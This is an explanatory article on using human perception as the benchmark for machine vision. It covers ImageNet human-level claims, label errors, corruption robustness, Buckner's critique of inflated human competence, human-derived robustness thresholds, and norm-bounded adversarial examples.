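# Human perception as a benchmark for machine vision: its assumptions and limits, and comparisons beyond object recognition

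## What is being compared when machines are measured against human vision

Machine vision, also called computer vision, is the field that builds computer systems to extract information from images, such as what a photograph shows, where things are in it, and how far away they are. People do the same work mostly without effort, and the field has taken them as its model from early on. Quanta Magazine's *Computers and Humans ‘See’ Differently. Does It Matter?* quotes the computer scientist John Tsotsos as saying that the first proposals, in the 1960s, already did this.

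Researchers today usually compare machine and human vision by testing object recognition, which means naming the category of the main object in an image, typically from a fixed list. They show a person and a program the same photographs and count the correct answers from each. Claims that a system is "human-level" or fragile often rest on these tests.

### From pixels to a category

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a size common in this research, with three colour values per pixel, it holds about 150,000 numbers. An image classifier is a program that takes these numbers and returns a category. This is difficult because pixel values are a poor guide to which object is in the image. Rust (2017), in *Do rats see like we see?*, points out that one object produces very different pixel patterns as its distance, angle and lighting change, while two different objects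 can produce similar ones.

Most classifiers since 2012 have been deep neural networks. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe such a network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, transforms the result and passes it on. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current era, has more than 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable parameters, which is small by later standards. Wichmann and Geirhos review experiments in which many networks relied much more on surface texture than on the object's shape. Popular accounts, including Quanta Magazine's, are therefore probably too simple when they describe a progression from pixels to edges and contours, then to whole objects, then to a guess. The network's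 final output is one positive number per category. These numbers add up to one, and the category with the largest number is the answer.

Engineers start with random weights, run a training set of labelled photographs through the network, and after each batch shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the right label's score. A network with millions of weights can memorise the whole training set, so engineers judge it by its performance on a test set of images kept out of training.

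The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, made this procedure standard. The organisers published labelled training images but withheld the labels of the test images, so teams had to send their predictions to a server for marking (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The 2012 edition had 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 100,000 test images (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*). Each image has one official label, although a photograph labelled "horse-cart" may also contain a minibus. The contest allowed for this by scoring top-5 error, the share of images for which the official label is not among the program's five best guesses.

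### Getting a comparable answer from a person

ImageNet's categories are often more specific than the names people naturally use. They include over a hundred breeds of dog, but most people who look at a German shepherd say "dog". To address this mismatch, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped a subset of the ImageNet categories into 16 everyday ones, among them dog, car, chair, knife, oven and elephant. Participants in a laboratory saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise for another 200, and then had to click one of the 16 categories. Much later work has used the same basic design.

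This is a forced-choice task, meaning the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. With 16 answers, random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. The patch of noise is a backward mask, a pattern shown immediately after an image to cut short processing of it. The brief view and the mask are meant to make the comparison fair. Standard networks pass information in one direction only, whereas the brain has feedback connections throughout, and the experimenters wanted to keep that difference from determining the result.

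The network still returns 1,000 numbers. Geirhos and colleagues added up the numbers for all the dog breeds to get a total for "dog", did the same for the other 15 groups, and took the highest total as the network's choice. This method favours everyday categories with many ImageNet entries. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used averages instead. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) also used averages, specifically to remove this imbalance. So even in the simplest comparison, where people and the network are asked the same question, researchers have to choose how to convert the network's numbers into an answer.

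DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, define core object recognition as the ability to recognise objects rapidly despite large variation in their appearance, and they attribute it to a largely one-way cascade of processing in the brain. In experiments, the term refers to what people can recognise from a brief central glimpse, within roughly one fixation (the short pause of the eye between two movements). It covers looking up from a phone and immediately recognising a bus, but not finding one's own bicycle in an overcrowded rack, an example from Wichmann and Geirhos. *Beyond core object recognition* also excludes heavily hidden and crowded objects, because they seem to need more than one-way processing.

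### Robustness and the images that test it

Robustness means continuing to answer correctly when the image changes in ways that should not affect the answer. People can still recognise a car through falling snow, and a classifier is robust to snow if it still answers "car". Somebody has to judge which changes should not affect the answer, and the usual test is whether people can still recognise the object.

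A corruption is a visible degradation of an image, such as noise, blur or occlusion, that the experimenter applies at graded strengths. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. They define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy over all corruptions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the world. In practice, the benchmark weights its 15 types equally, so frost counts as much as a change in brightness.

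An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that is absent from, or very rare in, a model's training data. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of confetti. People at their first carnival parade easily recognise objects through it, and a self-driving car should do the same even if its training images contained none. Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set as much as on the image. When the same researchers trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), it performed at chance on another kind of noise that looks much the same to people. Blur and noise were out-of-distribution for networks trained on ImageNet alone, but Li and colleagues found both in the huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images used to train later models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term has no clear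 meaning for people, because they learn from a lifetime of looking rather than from a finite, controlled training set.

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered in a small way so that a model makes an error while people are assumed to see the same content. Wichmann and Geirhos change each pixel in an ordinary photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, then labels the bananas a crocodile. Formally, suppose a classifier *f* gives an image *i* its correct label *l*. The altered image *i* + *δ* is adversarial if *f*(*i* + *δ*) differs from *l* even though the size of the change *δ* is below a small bound *ε*.

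Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call such changes "intentionally worst-case". Corruptions such as snow do not depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker searches for the change that most harms a particular one. A network can therefore do well on average over fog, blur and noise and still fail on a change hardly anyone can see. The formula also includes no human judgment of whether the content has changed. It limits the size of the change and assumes that a small change preserves the content. That assumption is safe at 1% per pixel but less so as *ε* grows, because a large enough bound would allow an attacker to replace the bananas with an actual crocodile.

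### Three questions in the phrase "human-level"

A report that a system has reached human level can be about its score, its errors or how it works, and a system can match humans in one of these without matching them in the others.

One of the three comparisons is whether the machine scores as high as humans on accuracy, the share of images an observer gets right. Accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure and the one that tends to appear in headlines.

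A machine can be as accurate as a person and still err on different images. If two observers each get 90 of 100 photographs right, their ten misses may be the same ten or may not overlap at all. Any measure of this overlap has to account for chance, because accurate observers often agree by luck. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 81 images and both wrong on about one, so they will agree on about 82 of the 100 by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted a statistic from the social sciences to discount this chance agreement. The agreement between two people is a sensible yardstick for a machine, as Xu and colleagues argue, because people do not match one another perfectly either.

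Two visual systems could in principle give the same answer for every image, mistakes included, and still work in different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that always produce the same ordered list but use different steps. Systems that share a strategy should find the same images hard, so an absence of shared errors is evidence against a shared strategy, but even many shared errors do not establish that the strategy is the same.

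Clear photographs are of little use for comparing people and networks on anything beyond accuracy. In the 2020 study, both were right about 96% of the time on ordinary ImageNet pictures sorted into the 16 everyday categories, which left few errors to compare. Researchers therefore degrade the images until both begin to fail. The same blurred and noisy pictures are used to test robustness and to produce errors for comparing strategies, and results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other.

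### From the ImageNet contest to the present

In 2010 the winning entry in the ImageNet contest had a top-5 error of 28.2%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). AlexNet brought the figure to 16.4% in 2012, down from 25.8% the year before, and deep networks won every edition after that. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported 4.94%, just below a human error of 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had measured, in a paper whose title included "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". (*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the credit for passing the human figure to ResNet, which won that year's contest with 3.57%.) The team warned that its result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.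 The contest dropped its classification track after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

Researchers had begun to doubt what these scores meant before machines beat the human figure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already shown that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The weakness has persisted through a decade of attempted defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still examines how common it is. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three leading networks on twelve kinds of image distortion and found people more robust on nearly all of them. People now outperformed the networks because the researchers had changed the images, not because the networks had become worse since 2015.

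Networks changed over the next few years, and the amount of training data seems to have mattered more than their design. Wichmann and Geirhos report a 2021 retest of 52 networks in which those trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness, though none matched people on strong blur. By 2025, models did better than people on some tests. Li and colleagues invented six distortions that are rare even on the web, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of them. The multimodal models tested, which take images and text together and answer in words, were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both date from 2024, so the result predates current systems.

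The evidence suggests that the machines of the mid-2020s caught up with people's scores on the task, but that their errors changed much less and still differed from people's. Li and colleagues found that their models' agreement with people on which images were hard was in the same range as that of older networks. Xu and colleagues reanalysed existing human data and found no model that agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another.

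### Why object recognition became the default task

Comparisons often use object recognition, largely for practical reasons. The answer is a single word from a list, so a person can give it with one click and a computer can mark it. ImageNet supplied millions of labelled photographs. Human responses have also accumulated. The 2018 experiments produced 82,880, the 2021 retest drew on more than 85,000, and Li and colleagues added 11,400. Anyone with a new model can now run it on the same images and compare it with people without testing new participants.

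Wichmann and Geirhos also give reasons of principle for using object recognition: it matters a great deal to people, it is hard to compute, networks are best at it, and neuroscientists have proposed networks trained on it as models of the part of the brain that does it. Wichmann and Geirhos conclude that core object recognition is perhaps the best single task for comparing people and networks. They add that vision also includes judging distances, surface angles and materials, and guiding movement. A list of 16 nouns can't test any of these abilities, which is a reason to compare people and networks on other tasks too.

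## Why people are taken as the reference, and what that assumes

A human reference is the human performance, measured or assumed, against which researchers judge a machine. They use one for four reasons, each resting on its own premise.

- People supply the labels on the test images, so they define the right answer. The premise is that the labels record what people see, and do so more reliably than the machines under test.
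- People recognise objects through snow, blur and odd angles, which proves that a robust solution exists. This only sets a target for machines if a camera system could reach the same solution, and should.
- People have to rely on the machine, and they can foresee errors of the kind they make themselves. The premise is that human-like errors really are easier to foresee, or do less harm.
- The machine may serve as a scientific model of human vision. Here similar behaviour has to be evidence of similar processing.

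### Labels as the right answer

People define the right answers on ImageNet, so a human error there is a disagreement between one person looking at a photograph and a label that other people approved years earlier. The 5.1% human error rate that He and colleagues' network beat in 2015 is based on a single person's answers.

Russakovsky and colleagues tested two trained annotators on a web page that showed each test photograph beside all 1,000 categories, with 13 example images per category, and let them pick five categories. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on only 100, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, had estimated error rates of 6.8% and 5.8% on the same two samples, so it did worse than the first annotator but better than the second. The first annotator's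 score became known as "human-level performance". Sampling error alone gives that score a range of roughly 4% to 6%, so the improvement of 0.16 percentage points by He and colleagues' network means very little.

Many of the better annotator's mistakes also had causes other than poor eyesight. Of about 76 errors, 28 were confusions between similar breeds or species, and another 18 happened because the annotator did not realise the right category was on the list. A few more came from unrepresentative example images. If all 13 pictures of a Kelpie (an Australian sheepdog) show a black coat, a person may wrongly rule out a brown one.

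The labels themselves can also be wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues judged that about 5 of the 1,500 images, or 0.3%, were mislabelled. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled from scratch the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for most testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the images had several valid labels, and that 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 12%. The earlier team looked for wrong labels while inspecting the images that the annotator or GoogLeNet had missed, and when an observer has five guesses, a wrong but plausible label can easily match one of them and go unnoticed.

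People only partly supplied the labels. According to Volkov and colleagues, the label was typically the search query that had retrieved the image from the web. People then confirmed it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports experiments that repeated this set-up, in which annotators regularly accepted several other labels for the same image as well. Someone who only has to say whether a picture contains a pier will accept "pier" even if most people would have called it a bridge.

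Sometimes people can't determine the correct label for an image, however long they look at it. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts can hardly tell apart from it. Volkov and colleagues settled which snake it was by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The correct label depended on the snake's species, not on what people saw in the photograph.

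Wrong labels matter most for the images on which classifiers seem to do worst. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the validation set and identified the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among those for which relabelling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% were correctly labelled but showed several listed objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object. Guo also cites a 2022 study by Vasudevan and colleagues, which found that about half of the top models' remaining mistakes were not real mistakes.

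Relabelling does not provide a purely human standard either, because machines take part in it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that in ReaL, a relabelling from 2020, an original label counted as correct if six chosen networks all agreed with it, and people reviewed only the rest. Volkov and colleagues' seven annotators saw a network's top 20 guesses beside each image, which the team acknowledges may have influenced them. On a set of hard images where the multimodal model GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer, or added it to theirs, about half the time. Guo compared the two relabellings and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

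The networks may have learned the labels' quirks too. When Volkov and colleagues rescored models to count any valid label as correct, the multimodal model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%. A likely explanation is that EVA-02 had already learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels, including which of several objects the official label tends to name. A high score would then partly measure familiarity with how a dataset was put together.

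Human labels are still a reasonable standard for scoring models where people readily agree, as they do on whether a picture shows a dog or a chair. The 16 everyday categories of the 2018 experiments avoid most of the trouble with breeds and species. But on the full list of 1,000 categories, "better than human" mostly means only that a model matched these labels more often than one careful annotator did.

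### What human robustness proves

When people recognise a car through falling snow, they show that the picture still holds enough information for some system to find the car. Without that proof, a classifier's failure might only mean the task is impossible. But people also rely on knowledge and abilities that don't come from the picture.

Some of people's advantage comes from knowledge that isn't in the image. In Russakovsky and colleagues' sample, about 22 of GoogLeNet's roughly 102 errors involved small or thin objects, and none of the annotator's did. People can tell from a few feathers near someone's hand that the hand is probably holding a quill, because they know how quills are used. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs has to get that knowledge another way or do without it.

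The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people also have far more practice than it seems. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) considers an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy from changing angles, and the brain replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner concludes that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than the single example common sense suggests. In a separate discussion of learning from rewards, he adds that over millions of lives, natural selection shaped the sense organs, bodies and brains with which people learn.

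So human robustness does not show that a network can become robust by training on 1.2 million labelled still images. A network might still become robust in another way, and the gains that came with much larger training sets suggest that it can close some of the gap with people without having a body.

People are not the best possible observers, so whether a camera system should copy the human solution is a separate question. In 2014, Borji and Itti's *Human vs. computer in scene and object recognition* compared people with 14 programs on seven sets of images. The programs predated deep networks and relied on hand-designed measurements, such as counts of edges in each direction. In one test, people who saw photographs of six kinds of scene for 17 to 87 milliseconds named 77.3% correctly, while most of the programs scored above 80%. Borji and Itti explain that the information was there but people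 did not have time to extract it. People coped better than the programs when photographs of animals were turned on their side or upside down. Just as human success proves that a picture contains enough information for a task, a machine's success where people fail proves that it contains information they miss. Human accuracy is therefore a sensible minimum to ask of a camera in snow or fog, but designers can aim higher.

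### Errors that people can foresee

Borji and Itti also argue that in some applications perfect accuracy is not necessarily the goal, and it is preferable for a machine to fail where people fail. Their examples are personal robots and other machines that interact with people. They add that some errors are "show-stoppers" while others let a system degrade gracefully, and a plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

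To measure the resemblance, they recorded how often people mistook each category for each other category and did the same for every program. They then discarded the correct answers and correlated each program's table with the human one. A program could be accurate without making the same mistakes as people. LBP, which classifies images by their fine texture, was among the better performers on several tests, but its confusions often had little in common with people's.

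None of this shows that human-like errors are worth having. Borji and Itti say such errors are valuable for robots, but they don't test this or discuss whether people foresee them. The idea has some intuitive appeal. A driver who knows that fog hides cyclists will be wary of a car's cameras in fog, but will have no similar reason to expect trouble from stickers on a road sign that confuse only networks.

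However, people can sometimes foresee errors they would never make. Buckner describes a 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone with "rubbish images", patterns that seem meaningless to people but that networks confidently assign to a category. When participants chose from a list of candidate labels, they guessed the network's label with high accuracy. A driver anticipating a failure on the road would have no such list and no hint that anything is wrong. Still, the result suggests that a network can be predictable to people without resembling them, and that a user who needs predictability may not need resemblance.

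Resemblance is also a drawback when a person and a machine check each other. In Russakovsky and colleagues' sample of 1,500 images, the better annotator missed about 76, GoogLeNet missed about 102, and both missed only 30. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been wrong on 2% of the images. Nobody always knows, so that is a best case, but if GoogLeNet had failed on every image the annotator failed on, the best case would have been 5.1%. The improvement comes entirely from errors that the two do not share. Borji and Itti's preference therefore suits a household robot better than a system meant to catch what a tired inspector overlooks.

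### The machine as a model of human vision

Researchers who want a model of human vision have to compare it with human vision. They would rank a network that recognises exactly as much as people do above one that recognises more, which reverses the usual order. Faulty labels also do less damage, provided the researchers compare the network's answers directly with people's. For example, if most people call a sidewinder a viper, a good model of human vision does too.

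It is hard to decide which resemblances between a model and people count. Buckner points out that scientific models usually need to reproduce only parts of their target, or an idealised version of it, and that a network's need for electricity, for example, should not count against it. A common proposal is that the model must share people's underlying competence but not every limit on their performance. Buckner worries that researchers can define a competence to suit what interests them, which can make a difference of interest look like a dispute about facts.

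A full model of how people recognise objects must make the same errors as people. But matching errors do not establish that the model and people use the same strategy, so a modeller needs further evidence, such as results on new kinds of image for which rival explanations predict different mistakes.

### Buckner's charge of inflated human competence

All four reasons require a fair account of what people can do, and Buckner thinks critics of neural networks often lack one. He calls their error "anthropofabulation", which combines defining an ability by the form it takes in humans with exaggerating how well humans exercise it. The exaggeration comes from introspection and cultural tradition, which lead people to think they are more rational and less dependent on helpful surroundings than experiments suggest.

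Buckner takes the diagnosis from research on animals. Psychologists have compared children sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas, and attributed the difference in scores to species. He argues that comparisons between humans and machines contain similar mismatches, and works through four criticisms of deep networks, of which the most relevant to robustness is that they are brittle.

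The brittleness objection is based on adversarial examples. In the best-known case, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change that people cannot see. Critics infer that the network never had the knowledge of categories that people have, and that its good scores on ordinary photographs are misleading. This inference assumes that people see such images differently from the network and that the network's answer is a mistake.

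Buckner challenges the first assumption with two experiments. In one, Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that altered pictures can also fool people, for example by making a cat look like a dog, though Buckner grants that this is still controversial. In the other, Zhou and Firestone tested people on rubbish images. Buckner notes that networks had to pick a label from a list, whereas people can normally say that a picture shows nothing in particular. When people also had to choose a label, they could tell which one the network had picked. He compares this to an inkblot that looks like a duck, though nobody thinks it is one. The network's label may correctly reflect the likeness, and the network may only lack a way to express the difference between resembling a duck and being one. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find that distinction hard.

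Buckner cites work by Ilyas and colleagues against the second assumption. They trained networks only on adversarial examples, and the networks still did well on new, natural photographs. When they removed the features that made networks vulnerable from the training images, accuracy on natural photographs fell. These features therefore carry real information about the content of ordinary pictures, and perhaps people ignore them only because human eyes are not sharp enough. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier draft of the argument, Buckner asks whether machines should be limited to features that happen to be natural for human perception or should use anything that predicts well. He sees no way to defend the limit without favouring the human way of seeing.

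He rejects only the inference from "this network can be fooled" to "its intelligence is fake". He accepts that adversarial examples remain a security threat, and does not claim to have shown that networks and people are deeply alike. He also reports a reviewer's concern that networks may ignore structural relationships that seem obvious to humans.

Critics can reasonably reply that the altered photograph still shows a panda, so the label "gibbon" is wrong whatever one believes about human competence. Features that predict well across a large collection of photographs can still give the wrong answer for this one. The test with rubbish images is not much help here, because those images have no correct label, while the altered panda does.

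Critics can also answer the charge of exaggeration by testing people instead of assuming how they would perform. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of her keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Melanie Mitchell recommends giving people and models the same altered test items and adding control experiments to check whether a model gets right answers by a shortcut. She agrees with Buckner that the study of animals is the place to learn these methods, but she worries more about giving machines too much credit. Her examples come from language and grid puzzles. In a standard one, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to work out what pqrs should change to. When she and Martha Lewis set such puzzles in a reshuffled alphabet, people did about as well as before, while the GPT models they tested did substantially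 worse.

The 2018 comparison on distorted photographs meets the same standard, because people and networks saw the same distortions. People did better, and an inflated picture of humans cannot explain that result. Buckner's criticism is stronger against claims about adversarial examples, where researchers often assume how people would answer instead of testing them. Even there, it undermines only conclusions about what kind of mind a network has. An engineer still has to fix a car camera that misreads signs, whether or not the criticism holds.

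### Which purpose calls for which match

The table sets out what each use of a machine requires of a comparison with people.

| Purpose | Equal accuracy? | Similar errors? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting everyday photographs as people would | Yes, as a minimum | No | People's shared judgement is the scoring key |
| Keeping a camera system reliable in snow or fog | Yes, as a minimum | No | People prove that the image holds enough information, and a machine may extract more |
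| Working alongside people, as a household robot does | Enough for the job | Perhaps | Borji and Itti favour shared failures but did not test the benefit |
| Catching what a person overlooks | No | No, different errors are better | Neither observer can correct a mistake that both make |
| Modelling human vision scientifically | Yes, neither higher nor lower | Yes | People's answers, mistakes included, are the data to explain |
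| Identifying a species from a photograph | No | No | Biology settles the answer, and most people do not know it |

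## Defining robustness by what people can still recognise

An engineer who wants a camera system to be at least as reliable as a person in fog has to decide how much fog the system must withstand. ImageNet-C, the corruption test by Hendrycks and Dietterich, uses five preselected strengths for each corruption, so it doesn't settle this. A more principled way is to measure how much fog people can see through and require the machine to cope with at least that much. For changes too small to notice, researchers have mostly limited the size of the change and assumed, without measuring, that people's answers stay the same within the limit.

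### From a visible change to a written requirement

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the rule that if a change does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's either. They work in software engineering, where teams need a precise requirement before they can check whether a component meets it.

They took 50 image alterations from two software collections and compared them with a checklist of hazards for computer vision, such as a lens that is out of focus. Forty-five matched a hazard. From these, they dropped the ones that cannot vary smoothly in strength and kept one per hazard, which left eight: frost, defocus blur, Gaussian noise (random speckle), JPEG compression, brightness changes, contrast changes and two kinds of colour change.

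The strength setting in the software is a poor measure of how much an image has changed. Brightening a dark photograph may reveal a car, while brightening an already bright one by the same amount may hide it. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible result, using two existing formulas for image quality. VSNR estimates whether people could see the change at all, and is infinite if they could not. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for perfect quality, lower for a degraded image, and above 1 if the alteration improved the image. The visual change Δv between an original *i* and its altered version *i′* is then:

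- Δv(*i*, *i′*) = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1
- Δv(*i*, *i′*) = 1 − VIF(*i*, *i′*) otherwise

In their paper, one altered car photograph has a visual change of 0.507, and a more heavily altered version of the same photograph has 0.985.

About 2,000 people then took part in experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and answered "car" or "not car". For each of the eight alterations, the researchers prepared 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered photograph, covering the full range of Δv, and collected five answers per image. This gave 40,000 answers for altered photographs and 40,000 for originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The originals provided a fair baseline, which is somewhat below 100% because people also make mistakes on clear pictures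 shown this briefly.

To find the threshold *t*, Hu and colleagues sorted the altered photographs into intervals of Δv, smoothed the results, and calculated people's accuracy in each interval. *t* is the visual change at which accuracy falls below the baseline by a statistically significant amount. They estimated a second threshold, *u*, in the same way from how often people's answers to the altered photographs matched the answers to the originals. The baseline for *u* was the 5% of pairs with the smallest visual change.

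"Does not affect people" therefore means this experiment could not detect an effect. With more participants, smaller drops would become significant and the thresholds would probably be lower.

The table gives the thresholds for six kinds of alteration. The team repeated the experiment with four alterations, using CIFAR-10, a collection of low-resolution photographs in ten categories.

| Alteration | ImageNet: correct answers (*t*) | ImageNet: same answers (*u*) | CIFAR-10: correct answers (*t*) | CIFAR-10: same answers (*u*) |
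|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

The thresholds in each column differ between alterations, so Δv does not capture what matters for recognition. People tolerated a visual change of 0.98 from blur but only 0.48 from colour jitter. VIF matches people's opinions of image quality better than rival formulas do, but a picture of a car can look terrible and still be easy to recognise. The formula therefore cannot replace the experiment, and a team that adds a ninth alteration or uses a new collection of images has to test people again. The ImageNet curves hardly moved when Hu and colleagues recalculated them from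 random subsets with 60% of the images, but the frost threshold was 0.84 for ImageNet and 0.61 for CIFAR-10.

### Correct answers and unchanged answers

The thresholds give two requirements. Let *A*₀ be the machine's accuracy on the original photographs and *A*(*t*) its accuracy on altered photographs with a visual change of at most *t*. To keep its correct answers, the machine must satisfy

*A*(*t*) ≥ *A*₀.

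For the second requirement, let *S*(*u*) be the share of pairs, among those with a visual change of at most *u*, for which the machine gives the original and the altered photograph the same answer. Let *e* be the visual change that marks off the 5% least altered pairs. To keep its answers the same, the machine must satisfy

*S*(*u*) ≥ *S*(*e*).

This second check compares the machine only with itself, so the test photographs don't need labels. That makes it useful for large amounts of unlabelled road footage, for example.

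The following example is invented. Suppose people have to say whether a photograph shows a bus, and their accuracy in fog is as follows.

| Visual change | People's accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 96% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 94% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 83% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60% |

The dip to 94% is within chance variation and the fall to 83% is not, so *t* is 0.6. This example assumes that *u* is also 0.6. A network gets 970 of 1,000 clear photographs right. In fog up to the threshold, it gets 20 of those wrong but gets 20 others right that it had missed. Its accuracy is still 97%, so it meets the first requirement. However, it has changed 40 of its 1,000 answers, so *S*(*u*) is 96%. If it keeps its answer for 99% of the least altered pairs, it misses the second requirement by three percentage points. Neither requirement covers its answers at a visual change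 of 0.7, which is above both thresholds.

### What the automatic check found

To test a network, a program draws batches of photographs, alters each one by a random amount within the threshold, and calculates the average shortfall *D* = *A*₀ − *A*(*t*) and its standard deviation *σ*. The network passes with 95% confidence if *D* + 1.645*σ* ≤ 0. Hu and colleagues apply this test to ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, using 200 batches of 50 photographs. The shortfall was 0.0045 and its standard deviation 0.0061, which gives *D* + 1.645*σ* ≈ 0.0145, so ResNet-50 failed.

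None of the 13 networks tested passed, but this is less informative than how much accuracy they lost. When the standard deviation is 0.0061, a network has to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy photographs than on clear ones to pass. ResNet-50 cannot do that, because it already gets 99.5% of the clear ones right. On ImageNet photographs, no network lost much more than half a percentage point of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the losses were larger, and the worst was a fall from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. These scores are for telling cars from everything else, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000 categories.

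The check also exposed problems that ordinary benchmarks had missed. ImageNet-C includes brightness changes beyond what people tolerate, while its noise, blur and frost do not reach the human threshold. On JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 network ranked second of seven on the standard benchmark and on keeping correct answers, but last on keeping the same answers, whether right or wrong. Its answers matched for 93.7% of pairs, against a target of 99.9%.

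Both requirements concern only whether the machine stays constant. A machine that answered "car" to every picture would meet both, because its answer would never change and its accuracy would be equally poor on clear and altered photographs. Its low accuracy would reveal the problem. The problem is harder to notice in a network that sorts ordinary pictures correctly but ignores some changes that matter, and the usual definition of adversarial robustness can reward ignoring them.

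### The premise behind a limit on invisible changes

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) begins with a broad definition of adversarial examples that includes human judgement. If *h*(*i*) is the label people give an image *i*, and *f*(*i*) is the classifier's label, then an adversarial example is any image *i′* that someone has made so that *f*(*i′*) ≠ *h*(*i′*). Researchers using this definition would have to ask people to label each altered image, which is impractical when a program searches through very many of them.

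Researchers therefore usually fall back on the bounded definition, under which an altered image *i* + *δ* is adversarial if

*f*(*i* + *δ*) ≠ *l* and ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *l* is the correct label of the original image, and ‖*δ*‖ is a norm, a single number for the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the ℓ0 norm is the number of changed pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A classifier's robust error is the share of test images for which at least one change within the bound produces a wrong answer:

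robust error = average over test images of the maximum, over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, of [*f*(*i* + *δ*) ≠ *l*],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Written out, the assumption that a small change preserves the content is

*h*(*i* + *δ*) = *h*(*i*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The word "every" makes this a strong premise. Hu and colleagues' thresholds concern averages, so a few unusual images have little effect on them. An attack program, however, searches specifically for changes that make the network change its original label. If some change within the bound really does turn the image into something else, a good network will change its label too, and the formula will count that correct answer as an error.

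No norm closely matches what people see. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple. They also made a version of the original with random noise that people can't see, but whose ℓ2 size is exactly the same as that of the pineapple change. Any ℓ2 bound loose enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple. Under the ℓ∞ norm, if each pixel may change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle.

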